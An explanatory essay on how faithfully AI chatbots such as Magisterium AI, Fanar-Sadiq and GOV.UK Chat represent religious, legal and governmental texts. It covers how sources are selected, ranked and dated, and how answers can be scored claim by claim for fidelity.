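# How faithfully language models represent the religious, legal and institutional traditions they speak for

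## Systems that answer for a church, a legal code or a public body

A growing number of chatbots answer questions on behalf of a tradition, meaning a body of authoritative texts, the people entitled to interpret them and the methods they use. Catholics can ask one about Church doctrine, Muslims can ask another about almsgiving or inheritance, and people in the United Kingdom can ask a government app about childcare support or the State Pension. Lawyers pay for tools that search legislation and case law and draft a reply. Each system comes between readers and texts they would otherwise have to search themselves or ask a priest, jurist, lawyer or civil servant about.

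### Language models and system prompts

The software is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next. To answer a question, the model calculates which pieces are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. This procedure doesn't look up documents, so the model can produce a false statement or an invented quotation in the same assured tone as a true one. This is usually called hallucination, and the British government's guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns users about it.

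An organisation that builds a service on a language model can steer the model without retraining it by writing a system prompt. This is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the software places before every user's question, usually out of the user's sight. It may set the tone, rule out subjects or tell the model to use only certain texts. These instructions make some answers much more likely but do not guarantee them. After the first trial of the British government's chatbot, its lead data scientist explained in the comments beneath the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the team had used prompting to make the system rely "mainly" on the government pages supplied to it, and less on what the model had learned in training.

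A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude draws on everything in its training, and often on a web search. A restricted system is supposed to answer from a particular set of texts, called its corpus. Usually the software searches the corpus for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model itself is normally off-the-shelf. GOV.UK Chat runs on the model behind Claude. Magisterium AI, the best-known Catholic system, uses existing Gemini and GPT models from Google and OpenAI, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*.

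Press accounts tend to blur the difference between the documents a system retrieves and the text its model was trained on. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) described 27,000 Church-related documents as the only sources in Magisterium AI's language model. This cannot be literally true, because the product is built on Gemini and GPT, which were trained on far more text. The documents are separate from the model, which can still use its general knowledge to fill gaps in them.

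### Four systems in use

Magisterium AI is named after the magisterium, the Catholic Church's authority to teach and the teachings issued under it. Longbeard, a privately held company founded by the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched it in July 2023. At a forum in Rome covered in Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024), Sanders said the company created it because Catholics were already asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions, and ChatGPT did not show where its answers came from. Magisterium AI cites sources for its answers. When Sanders asked it at the forum what the Church says about Islam, it linked to six magisterial documents.

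Longbeard's corpus started with over 600 documents and had passed 8,000 by April 2024, as Sanders said in The Christian Post's *Catholic AI chatbot used by over 180K people* (2024). Catholic News Service counted about 5,700 magisterial documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy among them. In June 2026 ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) put the total at more than 32,000. Nearly all of this growth reflects what the company chose to digitise and add, since the Church issued far fewer new teachings over that period. The corpus also includes official yearbooks with statistics on baptisms, marriages and ordinations, according to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*. Critics dispute how the company mixes texts of different rank.

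Sanders reported over 180,000 users in 165 countries in April 2024. By July 2025, Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 users a month. The earlier figure was not monthly, so this need not mean a decline. Longbeard built the product as a research tool for converts, students, scholars and priests, but Forbes reports that within three weeks of the launch users were bringing it nuanced moral and personal questions. The company plans to release a separate model for such questions, Ephrem, in 2027.

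Fanar-Sadiq, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, answers questions about Islam in Arabic and English. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) report about 1.9 million uses in less than a year. Users rated 6,441 of the answers and liked 77.4% of them, but these ratings measure satisfaction, and users may like an answer that gives a wrong ruling.

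The system handles different types of question differently. One classifier decides whether a query concerns Islam. A second sorts it into one of nine classes, including legal rulings, Qur'an passages, prayer times and the calculation of zakat, the obligatory alms. Requests for a verse go to a lookup tool that copies the canonical text exactly. Zakat and inheritance calculations go to conventional rule-based programs, because language models are prone to arithmetic errors. The model composes answers only to the remaining questions, such as those on rulings and general Islamic knowledge, using passages found in a corpus. On a test set of 700 queries, the second classifier chose the right class 90.1% of the time, so about one query in ten would have been misrouted.

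GOV.UK Chat is the British government's own chatbot. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, began work on it in 2023 with the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. The chatbot draws on the 80,000 pages of guidance among the site's roughly 700,000 pages, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS switched it on in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those people were a small share of the app's 563,000 registered users. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and officials think the chatbot could handle up to half of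 them.

CoCounsel has the largest published user count among commercial legal tools. It retrieves from two other products of its owner, Thomson Reuters: Westlaw, a database of legislation and court decisions, and Practical Law, a library of guidance for practitioners, according to TechIntelPro's *Thomson Reuters CoCounsel reaches 1 million users globally*. The company's chief technology officer announced in February 2026 that CoCounsel had reached one million users, a number that *Transformation at Scale* (Hron, 2026) calls a sign of trust. The number is a poor measure of how many people ask a machine what a statute requires because, according to Decoder.ca's *Thomson Reuters Scales Enterprise AI* (2026), it also includes tax, audit, compliance, risk and trade staff across 107 countries.

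These usage figures are not comparable with one another. Longbeard and Thomson Reuters count people, the Qatari institute counts uses, and GDS counts both people and questions. All four operators reported their own figures.

### Who authorised them

When a system's answer includes "the Church teaches" or "you are entitled to", the Church or the government often has not endorsed the statement, though a user may reasonably assume that it has.

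| Who authorised the system | Examples | Connection to the institution |
|---|---|---|
| The institution itself | GOV.UK Chat; the US government's America.gov; Singapore's government chatbot; New York City's chatbot for businesses | A public body offers the service under its own name |
| A private company or group presenting the institution's teaching | Magisterium AI; Acutis AI; Father Justin | The operator is not an organ of the Church, though clergy may praise or use the product |
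| Nobody | Fanar-Sadiq; CoCounsel; ChatGPT when a user asks it about doctrine or law | The operator does not speak for a religious authority or a legislature |

Governments have been the quickest to release such systems under their own names. The US government's chatbot went live in September 2026, and the administration wants its site to become the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*). Singapore was still testing its chatbot in August, and officials stressed that it does not replace helplines or public-facing staff (CNA, 2026, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*).

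It is harder to tell whether the Catholic systems speak for the Church. Longbeard advertises Magisterium AI as the "answer engine for the Catholic Church". National Catholic Reporter quotes that phrase and disputes that the product always gives correct teaching. John Arnold, an English bishop, has endorsed it, but Longbeard is a private firm, and a bishop's endorsement does not authorize it to speak for the Church. Two brothers, Peter and Thomas Cooney, founded Acutis AI, which Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future* describes as a platform for answering questions through Catholic teaching. The apologetics group Catholic Answers created Father Justin, a chatbot presented as a priest, and soon "defrocked" it, as The Lamp's *Electric Priest* recounts.

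Fanar-Sadiq belongs in the last row because the computing institute that built it holds no religious office and claims none for the system. Abbas and colleagues write that it neither replaces qualified scholarly authority nor issues binding fatwas. This disclaimer rules out less than it appears to, because a fatwa is ordinarily a non-binding opinion that a qualified jurist gives in reply to a particular question. A user could accept the disclaimer in full and still treat the system's answer as a fatwa.

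An institution can also authorise a service without controlling the model underneath. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," Sanders told the Catholic news site Crux, arguing that the Church should not run its teaching on systems outside its control. *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026) discloses that Longbeard has long sponsored the site. The argument about control applies to Sanders's own product, which the Church does not own and which depends on models from two American technology companies. It applies to GOV.UK Chat too, because the British government chooses the pages and writes the instructions but rents the model from Anthropic.

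### Why fidelity matters more here

The standard for a system that answers for a church, a legal code or a public body is fidelity, the degree to which an answer gives what the relevant texts say on the question, including conditions and exceptions. If someone asks what the Catholic Church teaches about annulment, a humane and well-argued answer is wrong if the Church holds something else, whereas many different answers would do for someone who asks a general assistant for advice on a difficult marriage. Users of these systems also find it hard to notice errors, since most of them ask because they do not know the texts.

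Trust in a public body may discourage people from checking its chatbot's answers. In its first trial of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service (GDS) invited 1,000 users to a private pilot. Of the 157 people whose survey answers GDS analysed, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of the standard GDS sets for the site, and that in a few cases the system had presented incorrect information as fact. Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error, which GDS attributed to the credibility and duty of care that people associate with the GOV.UK brand.

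GDS did not publish a count of these users or a comparison with the same chatbot under a neutral name, so the size of the effect is unknown. People trust GOV.UK because civil servants write and check its pages. Nobody checks the chatbot's answers before users read them, but users trust them in the same way because they appear under the GOV.UK name.

Bishop Arnold's endorsement of Magisterium AI shows something similar. The Christian Post quotes him as saying that the program is "simply keeping in a store" what the Church teaches. That is a fair description of the corpus, but the model composes each answer afresh. Longbeard encourages the same reading in its app-store listing, which offers a "trustworthy source for Catholic teaching". In 2024 Catholic News Service reported that the system had answered "no" when asked whether a priest may bless people in a same-sex relationship, although recent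 Vatican guidance allowed priests to discern when such a blessing could be opportune. Because the answer came under the name Magisterium, a Catholic could take it for the Church's refusal, which would be less likely if it came from ChatGPT. Sanders responded that the answers may not all be perfect and that a user who suspects a flaw should talk to a human being. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help users who can't tell that an answer might be flawed.

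Abbas and colleagues likewise warn that users of Fanar-Sadiq may trust it too much, overlook the conditions attached to a ruling, or apply a summary everywhere even when schools of Islamic law legitimately differ.

Operators do try to counter this. GOV.UK Chat links to the pages it has used and flags when users should check the original guidance, and GDS says it does not attempt to give advice. There is also a serious case for building such systems. People will ask chatbots these questions whatever the institution does, and Sanders argues that a ban only drives them to tools that nobody in the Church can see or shape. A restricted system may well make fewer mistakes than a general one, but each mistake does more harm because the user is more likely to believe it. GDS has claimed 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat in tests. At that rate, about 1,500 of the 15,000 questions it received in its first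 seven weeks would have been given faulty answers in the government's name.

Churches have even less basis for judging models' answers. Sanders wants the Vatican's new commission on artificial intelligence to help establish an authoritative Catholic benchmark of how faithful different models are to Church teaching. Anyone designing such a benchmark would have to decide which texts count and who selects them, what a faithful answer must contain, and what a system should do when the texts conflict or don't address the question. They would also have to distinguish reporting a rule from applying it to someone's life, and someone would have to keep checking the answers once the public began to rely on them.

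## Which texts count as authoritative and who selects them

A chatbot gives one answer, so someone has to decide beforehand which texts it may use and which prevails when they differ. A library, by contrast, can shelve two editions of a text and let the reader choose between them.

Four properties define an authoritative corpus. Its boundary determines which texts count. Its ranking determines which text prevails in a conflict. Its dates of force record when each text took effect and when, if ever, another replaced it. The fourth property is who may change it. For a chatbot, the tradition's own authorities change the teaching or the law, and the operator changes the software's copy. If Parliament amends an Act on Monday, a chatbot may keep quoting the old wording until the operator updates its copy.

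### Closed and growing texts

The Qur'an is a closed text to which nobody may add. The most widely printed edition has 6,236 verses, although some older traditions of counting divide the same text differently. Because the text is closed, Fanar-Sadiq can copy verses from a fixed table instead of having a model generate them. But a closed text does not settle which verses govern conduct. Classical jurists held that some later revelations set aside rulings in earlier ones, and the chapters do not appear in the order of revelation, so a program with a perfect copy of the text would still need another source for the chronology.

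Popes issue new teachings and revise existing texts. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, a roughly 42,000-word encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on artificial intelligence, according to Harvard Divinity School (2026). From that day, any Catholic corpus without it was out of date on the subject. Pope Francis changed the 1983 Code of Canon Law, the Church's legal code, many times by decree, according to Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* (2023). Legislatures amend statutes in much the same way.

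Each fatwa in a collection answers a particular question, and a new fatwa does not repeal an old one. Sorting the collection by date would therefore do little to help a chatbot choose which opinion to follow.

### What Magisterium AI includes

In August 2023 Philip Larrey, a philosophy professor who chaired Magisterium AI's product advisory board, told Religion News Service that the system used only official Church documents. "It's never going to give you a wrong or false answer," he added. Within eight months the corpus also included works by theologians and philosophers.

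Sanders explained part of the expansion in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*. The documents available at launch included the Code of Canon Law and the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine. Users soon wanted to know what the Church would say about their own lives, but the system was poor at applying general principles to particular cases. Longbeard noticed that popes had done this for centuries in homilies and public audiences, so it added as many of those as it could. Sanders says they made "a huge difference". The additions also brought in a large body of informal teaching, which is generally less authoritative than a council's decree.

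Some users wanted the company to draw on fewer sources. One asked Longbeard to search only formal papal teaching and documents from councils and the Vatican offices with teaching authority, leaving out remarks such as those popes make in interviews on aeroplanes. Kenny Ang, a priest who teaches at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, discusses this request in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025), the fullest academic assessment of the system. He argues that official documents alone would leave too many questions unanswered. The magisterium has never ruled on the symbolism of fire in Matthew 3:11, for example, or on most obscure points of Church history.

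Ang also found that a high-ranking source may not be helpful. When he asked why the Holy Spirit had to come after Jesus's Ascension, Magisterium AI answered in seven vague paragraphs that cited two popes and an official rite. The Catholic Answers website explained the point better in two paragraphs, using a passage from the Letter to the Hebrews.

These are good reasons to include many kinds of text, but they also make it more important to describe the collection accurately. According to New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, an essay that objects to Catholic chatbots altogether, Sanders said in a December 2025 lecture that the system reads encyclicals, council decrees, canon law and the Catechism. That list omits the theologians. The *Magisterium AI FAQ* from Hallow, a prayer app that offers the system to its customers, includes them but wrongly counts the writings of saints among documents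 of the magisterium. A saint can be an outstanding theologian without holding any teaching office.

Longbeard selects the texts, with outside advice. David Nazar, then rector of the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome, chaired a scholarly advisory committee early in the project, according to The Pillar's *Theology and the machine*. Users can propose documents through a form on the site. Ang asks who is competent to decide what goes in but does not name a body that should.

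Much of the selection depends on what someone has scanned. In 2023 Nazar's institute was digitising 1,000 documents from its archives for the system, part of a collection that includes Syriac manuscripts brought to Rome after war broke out in Syria. Many other old texts, especially Latin ones, were still missing, and an academic whom Ang cites feared that this would tilt answers towards modern documents. *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reports that when an audience member at a conference in Rome in May 2025 asked about Western bias, Sanders said the company was working to add more varied theological sources and to digitise the libraries of the pontifical universities. He also ruled out filling gaps with machine-written Catholic texts. That keeps the corpus authentic, but a tradition with few digitised books will remain underrepresented until someone scans more.

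### The charge of favouritism

*The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a commentary published by Religion News Service, makes a harsher accusation that Magisterium AI's "programmers and bots" seem to look for documents they like and ignore those they do not. As evidence, the commentator describes asking the system about women deacons three times. It replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained deacons, and cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal. The commentator objects that the matter was still under discussion in the Synod on Synodality, Pope Francis's worldwide consultation on how the Church should govern itself, and that the system had presented opinion as fact.

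If the commentator's account is right, this is a serious failure of ranking, because the system used scholars' arguments to settle a question that the Church had left open. But it is weak evidence of favouritism, since the test covers one subject and the same commentary accepts that the system presents "unvarnished Catholic teaching" on homosexuality and COVID-19 vaccination. The ranking could also have an innocent explanation, as software that ranks texts by how closely they match a question about women deacons would place a journal article on the subject above a long synod document that treats it briefly, whatever the article's politics. The commentator also faults the system for lacking information about a deaconess ordained in the Greek Orthodox Church in Zimbabwe in 2024, but a corpus of Catholic teaching might reasonably leave that out.

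Longbeard generally answers that users should not mistake the tool for the authority. Catholic Stand reports that Sanders wrote to another critic, "The AI is not the Magisterium," and compared the product to a law library, which is not a judge. The comparison fits the collection better than the chatbot, because the chatbot, unlike a law library, picks five passages and drafts a conclusion from them.

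Sanders also argues that critics hold the system to a standard that no human teacher meets. His letter to a journal, *In Defense of Catholic AI* (Sanders, 2025), claims that the system's fidelity to Church teaching "far exceeds the average layperson" and that of many clergy. This may be true, but the letter gives no figures. Longbeard runs its own fidelity tests, which Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution are probably the best in the world for the Catholic faith. Such tests can show whether answers match the texts and positions that the company regards as authoritative, but they are unlikely to show whether it chose the wrong ones.

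### Why ranking is difficult

Ang had access to confidential company material and to feedback from more than 350 users, and first presented the work at a conference about the product. Ang writes sympathetically and finds the answers nuanced on the whole but sometimes thinly sourced. In more than 4% of the feedback, users asked for the system to distinguish better among documents, which Ang proposes to do by recency, authority and form.

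Ang uses "recency" to mean that a newer text generally prevails over an older one, as the 1983 Code prevails over the Code of 1917. "Authority" allows for older texts that still carry weight, such as those of Thomas Aquinas, who died in 1274 and still outweighs most later theologians. "Form" concerns wording that has aged badly, even where the Church still holds the conclusion. When a user asked in July 2023 why women cannot be ordained as priests, Magisterium AI cited a statement, attributed to Aquinas, that women are in a "state of subjection". Longbeard fixed this, and by May 2025 the system answered the question from the Catechism and a 1994 letter of John Paul II.

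Ang leaves developers to combine the criteria, which can conflict. Shadle (2024), in *Another Conversation with Magisterium AI*, describes asking the early system what Aquinas thought about religious liberty and getting the Church's current position instead. A preference for recent official texts suits someone who wants to know what the Church teaches, but not someone studying the thirteenth century. Longbeard later added a scholarly mode that searches historical works, which in effect lets the user choose between two rankings.

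Labelling each document with a level of authority would not be enough, because statements within one document can differ in rank. In Catholic theology, a council may define a doctrine infallibly and support it with arguments that are not infallible. The weight of a papal statement depends on the kind of document, how often popes have repeated the doctrine and how they express it. Ang points out that a pope could in principle define a dogma during a press conference on an aeroplane. Excluding every in-flight interview would therefore be a sensible rule of thumb, but Catholic doctrine does not rule such interviews out.

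Even specialists can disagree about how authoritative a text is. Ang gives a 2007 text on infants who die unbaptised as an example of recent magisterial teaching, but it came from the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican and has no teaching authority of its own.

### One paragraph, two versions

Paragraph 2267 of the Catechism shows why a corpus needs to record the dates of its texts. The 1997 version said that the Church's traditional teaching did not exclude the death penalty if it was the only possible way to defend human lives against an aggressor, but added that such cases were now very rare, if they existed at all. Pope Francis replaced this version in August 2018. The revised paragraph calls the death penalty "inadmissible" and commits the Church to working for its abolition worldwide.

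Suppose a system holds both versions of paragraph 2267 of the Catechism and a user asks whether the Catholic Church permits capital punishment. Most retrieval software begins with similarity search. It converts the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Both versions cover the same subject in much the same vocabulary, so both will score highly, and the older one may well come first. Its wording doesn't show that a pope has replaced it, because the replacement is recorded in a separate act of 2018.

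To answer correctly, the system needs a record for each version of a paragraph that gives the paragraph's number, the dates the wording took effect and ceased to apply, and the act that replaced it. For a question about the teaching on a particular date, the system can then use the version in force on that date. If the user mentions no date, it can use the version in force today.

| What the user asks | Version needed |
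|---|---|
| Does the Church permit the death penalty? | The 2018 text |
| What did the Catechism teach in 2005? | The 1997 text |
| Has the Church changed its teaching? | Both, with the act of 2018 and the Vatican's explanation of it |

Deleting the old version would correct the answer about current teaching but make the answers to the other questions worse. It would also leave the old position in other documents. The 1997 wording drew on John Paul II's 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*, which nobody has amended. Homilies and theological works from before 2018 repeat the same position, and a search could return any of them. The software would have to take the change to one paragraph into account when interpreting many other documents.

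Ang says that AI systems should cite the revised version of the paragraph, and tested Magisterium AI on the subject. The system attributed the difference between Aquinas and the current Catechism to the development of doctrine, which Ang calls a thoughtful response. Because Ang had quoted the revised wording in the question, the test showed that the system could explain the new text, but not whether it would have found that text unaided.

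Users cannot reliably correct the selection of texts. Magisterium AI kept to one named document when Ang asked about a topic "according to" it, but cited *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican's 2023 declaration on blessings, even when Ang told it to ignore the declaration. A year earlier, it had answered a journalist's question about same-sex blessings as if the declaration did not exist.

### Law and official guidance about law

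The homilies that Longbeard added restate doctrine in simpler terms for people who have to live by it. Governments likewise publish official guidance that explains legislation to the public. This guidance is not itself the law, and it omits detail so that people can follow it. A chatbot that answers from guidance, as GOV.UK Chat does, can therefore reproduce its source exactly and still misstate the statute.

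Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American tax law scholars, use the term "simplexity" for an agency's practice of presenting complicated law as though it were simple, without simplifying the law itself. They found that the publications the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), writes for taxpayers present contested law as clear rules, add the agency's own interpretations and leave out exceptions. Their article *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) examines the agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool that gives an answer after the user responds to a series of questions. They argue that simplexity is more powerful there than in a booklet because the answer is immediate, seems personal and comes without qualifications.

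A taxpayer who receives too generous an answer may later owe the tax, because informal guidance generally does not bind the IRS. If the answer is too strict, the taxpayer may give up a deduction that the statute allows. People who can afford an adviser are more likely to learn that they can take the deduction.

The case for simplifying is still strong. Few people can work out their tax from a statute, and many who tried would make worse mistakes than those in the guidance. A page that listed every exception would make the rule most readers need hard to find. Officials who answer the telephone simplify too, and Blank and Osofsky acknowledge that automated guidance is efficient and easy to use. The harm arises mainly when readers don't know the answer is simplified. A chatbot could reduce this harm by naming the guidance as its source, warning that exceptions exist and linking to the legislation.

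Adding the legislation to the corpus would not be enough, because guidance tends to rank higher in a similarity search, since it uses the same everyday language as the people asking. Auryth's *What is authority ranking*, a legal software vendor's account, describes a search that puts a 2025 administrative circular above a 2023 ruling by the Court of Cassation, a supreme court. The circular binds nobody outside the administration, but it is newer and closer to the wording of the question. The vendor advertises a remedy that multiplies each document's similarity score by a weight for its authority. If the circular scored 0.9 for similarity and the ruling 0.7, weights of 0.4 and 1 would change the scores to 0.36 and 0.7 and put the ruling first.

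An authority weight would not distinguish the two versions of paragraph 2267, since both come from the Catechism and would carry the same weight. A system has to tell them apart by date, and commercial publishers say that they use both authority and date. LexisNexis (2025) describes separate filters for recency and authority in its Canadian legal assistant. jxnl.co's *Authority in RAG Systems* (2025) recommends training a program to combine the signals, preferably with relevance labels drawn from real users' behaviour. That behaviour is a doubtful guide for law or doctrine, because if users preferred a clear circular to a difficult judgment, the program would learn to rank the circular higher.

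### What a published list would let outsiders check

The choice of texts settles much of the answer before a model starts writing. It determines whether a user who asks about women deacons gets an answer drawn from a synod or a journal, and whether one who asks about tax gets the statute or the tax office's summary. If nobody has scanned the manuscripts that discuss a question, a chatbot may also report that the tradition doesn't address it.

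Readers can use citations to check the texts behind an answer, but not to find out whether the system lacked a better text or ranked one too low. A published list of sources would help, and Longbeard already offers a source library on its website. Such a list would be most useful to critics if it gave each document's edition, issuing body, assigned rank, dates of force and date of entry into the corpus. A canon lawyer could then check whether the old paragraph 2267 was still there and how the operator had marked it. Anyone could work out how many days *Magnifica Humanitas* took to be added. The commentator who suspected Magisterium AI of favouritism could count the journals it includes and compare their outlooks, which would be far better evidence than one answer.

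A list would not reveal how the software weighs one document against another. *Fiducia Supplicans* could have appeared on the list in April 2024 and still have had no effect on the answer about blessings. To find out why, an outsider would need to see the passages that the search returned for that question, including any that the model received but did not cite.

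## What makes an answer faithful to its source

A chatbot can have the right texts, find the right passage and still misreport it. Fidelity is the match between an answer and its corpus, so it depends on which texts the corpus includes and on their date. Tax guidance changes, for example, and the Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty has been revised.

### Truth, satisfaction and shared values

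Fidelity to a source differs from truth about the world. Thomas Aquinas believed that earthly things consist of earth, air, fire and water. A chatbot that reports this is faithful to Aquinas, although the chemistry is wrong. Conversely, a chatbot asked how Islamic law treats fasting while ill would be unfaithful if it added sound medical advice from its training as though jurists had given it. So people who disagree about whether purgatory exists can still agree on whether an answer gives the Catholic teaching about it. Fidelity and truth are closer in law, where the text in force largely determines what people may do.

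Fanar-Sadiq's ratings measure users' approval, which is also distinct from faithfulness to the source. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) compared AI search engines on how well their citations supported their statements and how useful people found their answers, and found that the trade-off between the two varied by system.

A model can also agree with a faith's values without knowing its texts. The IslamTrust benchmark measures how closely models agree with consensus Islamic ethics, and GPT-4 scored only 66.5% on it, according to *IslamicMMLU* (2026). A model could do well on such a test by favouring honesty and charity, and still misquote a verse about charity. A secular historian can describe Islamic law accurately without sharing its commitments. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) examines whether models' writing about Islam is theologically accurate, properly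 attributed and respectfully expressed. Accuracy and attribution are matters of fidelity. Believers can reasonably want respect as well, but an irreverent answer can still report the texts correctly.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A grader measures fidelity by splitting an answer into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own and checking each claim against the texts. An expert also lists the points that a correct answer must state.

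| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | claims that the retrieved passages support ÷ all claims |
| Correctness | claims that hold under the whole corpus in force ÷ all claims |
| Completeness | required points that the answer states ÷ all required points |
| Citation precision | citations that support their claim ÷ all citations |

Researchers developed the parts of this scheme separately. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) credits ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, with automated measures of citation quality, and FActScore, also from 2023, with splitting long answers into small facts. The names for these parts vary between papers. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) calls completeness "correctness recall", meaning the share of key points that an answer captures.

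New York's labour law makes a convenient example. The New York State Senate's *Section 196-D Gratuities* begins with a ban. No employer may demand or accept any part of an employee's tips, directly or indirectly, or keep any part of a charge that purports to be a tip. The next sentence exempts the checking of hats, coats and other apparel. Suppose that this section is the entire corpus, and that a restaurant owner asks whether the business may keep any of its staff's tips. The search returns only the opening ban, and the model writes an answer with five claims:

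1. The employer may not demand a share of employees' tips.
2. The employer may not accept a share, even if an employee offers one.
3. The employer may not take a share indirectly.
4. The employer may not keep any of a charge that it presents to customers as a tip.
5. The ban covers cloakroom attendants as well as waiters.

Cloakroom attendants are employees, so the retrieved ban supports all five claims and groundedness is 5/5, or 1.0. But the cloakroom exemption, which the search missed, makes the fifth claim false, so correctness is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose the expert required four points: the ban on demanding or accepting tips, the ban on taking them indirectly, the ban on keeping charges that look like tips, and the cloakroom exemption. The answer states all but the exemption, so completeness is 3/4, or 0.75. If every claim cites the ban, citation precision is 1.0.

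The answer gets perfect marks for groundedness and citation precision because both are scored only against the passages that the system found. To notice the error, a grader has to know that the exemption exists.

The same answer can also get different scores depending on how people count. If the grader treats the first three claims as one, the answer has three claims and its correctness drops to 2/3, or about 0.67. If the expert also requires the section's provisions on banquets and on waiters who share tips with busboys, completeness drops to 3/6, or 0.5. Scores are comparable only when graders split answers by the same rule and use the same list of required points.

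Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. An answer that stated only the ban on demanding or accepting tips would score 1.0 for groundedness and correctness but 0.25 for completeness. A longer answer can cover more of the required points, but it also has more room for mistakes. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,000 Arabic answers on Islam, history, science and geography. Experts found errors in 20.2% of answers of at most five words and in 59.3% of those with 16 to 30 words. The rate was slightly lower for answers longer than that, so length is only a rough guide to the risk of error.

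Some researchers also check whether an answer cites the sources it should. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) lists the sources an ideal answer would use, then multiplies the share of them that the answer cites by the share of claims that the cited sources support. In the tips example, the ideal answer would cite both the ban and the exemption. The model's answer cites only the ban, which supports all its claims, so it scores 0.5 × 1.0, or 0.5. The same method can show where the fault lies. Here the search found only one of the two provisions and the model used it, so the search needs fixing.

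A citation can support a claim even if the model didn't use the cited document to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model might write the Catholic Church's position on capital punishment from memory of its training data, then add a link to paragraph 2267 of the Catechism. Citation precision would be 1.0 because the paragraph supports the claim, but the citation would not be faithful. If a pope revised the paragraph again, the model might keep giving the old teaching with a link to the new text. An operator can test for this by altering a passage in a private copy of the corpus and checking whether the answer changes.

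### Invented citations, misleading quotations and false conclusions

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a user that Muslims must fast in Ramadan, but supports this with an invented hadith (a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words or actions). If the grader counts the ruling and the attribution as separate claims, correctness is 0.5 because only the ruling is true, and citation precision is 0 because the only source cited does not exist. The user may repeat the invented hadith to others, or fail to find it and wrongly doubt the ruling.

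Bekhouche and colleagues can count an answer as a hallucination even when its main point is correct. One of their questions was which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where worshippers prostrate themselves. The model correctly named al-Hajj, but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. The annotators labelled the answer a hallucination and marked only the number 29 as wrong. This strictness suits religious and legal answers, because readers use the references to check what they have read. But the same label also covers answers that are entirely wrong, so it is worth recording exactly where each error occurs.

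Of the 1,000 answers about Islam in the dataset, 497 contained at least one error. Wrong evidence or poor grounding, such as a wrong verse number or a statement credited to the wrong scholar, made up 60.9% of the errors annotators marked in these answers. In the science answers, 92.6% of the marked errors were plain factual mistakes. The contrast may come partly from the questions, since a question about the Qur'an is more likely to call for a reference than one about physics. It doesn't come from a difference between models, because the same 9-billion-parameter Fanar model wrote all the answers.

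An answer can quote its source exactly and still misrepresent it. Verse 4 of chapter 107 of the Qur'an reads, in full, "So woe to those who pray". The next verse limits this to people who are heedless of their prayers. A chatbot could quote verse 4 exactly to support a claim that the Qur'an condemns prayer, and a check of the wording would miss the error. The grader has to read enough of the surrounding text to assess the claim that the quotation is meant to support. Fanar-Sadiq's verse lookup tool prevents misquotation but not the misuse of an accurate quotation.

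New York City's chatbot for businesses made a different mistake, drawing a false conclusion from a real rule. In 2024, a user asked it whether an employer could take a cut of a worker's tips. Its reply, reproduced in Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024), began with "Yes" and cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting. The chatbot explained that employers must report the tips that employees declare, and that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must declare all of them to their employer. It concluded that employers may "therefore" take a portion. Quartz asked the chatbot the same question and got a similar answer. The city took the chatbot down in February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

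Wilkins, in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, accepts the chatbot's statements about reporting as accurate but calls its analysis of them "laughably wrong". Having to report money doesn't give anyone a right to keep it, and section 196-d forbids employers to take it. Two of the reply's three claims are correct and supported by the cited page, so it scores about 0.67 for both groundedness and correctness. That score is far too high, because only the false claim answers the question. A grader should score the direct answer separately from the supporting detail.

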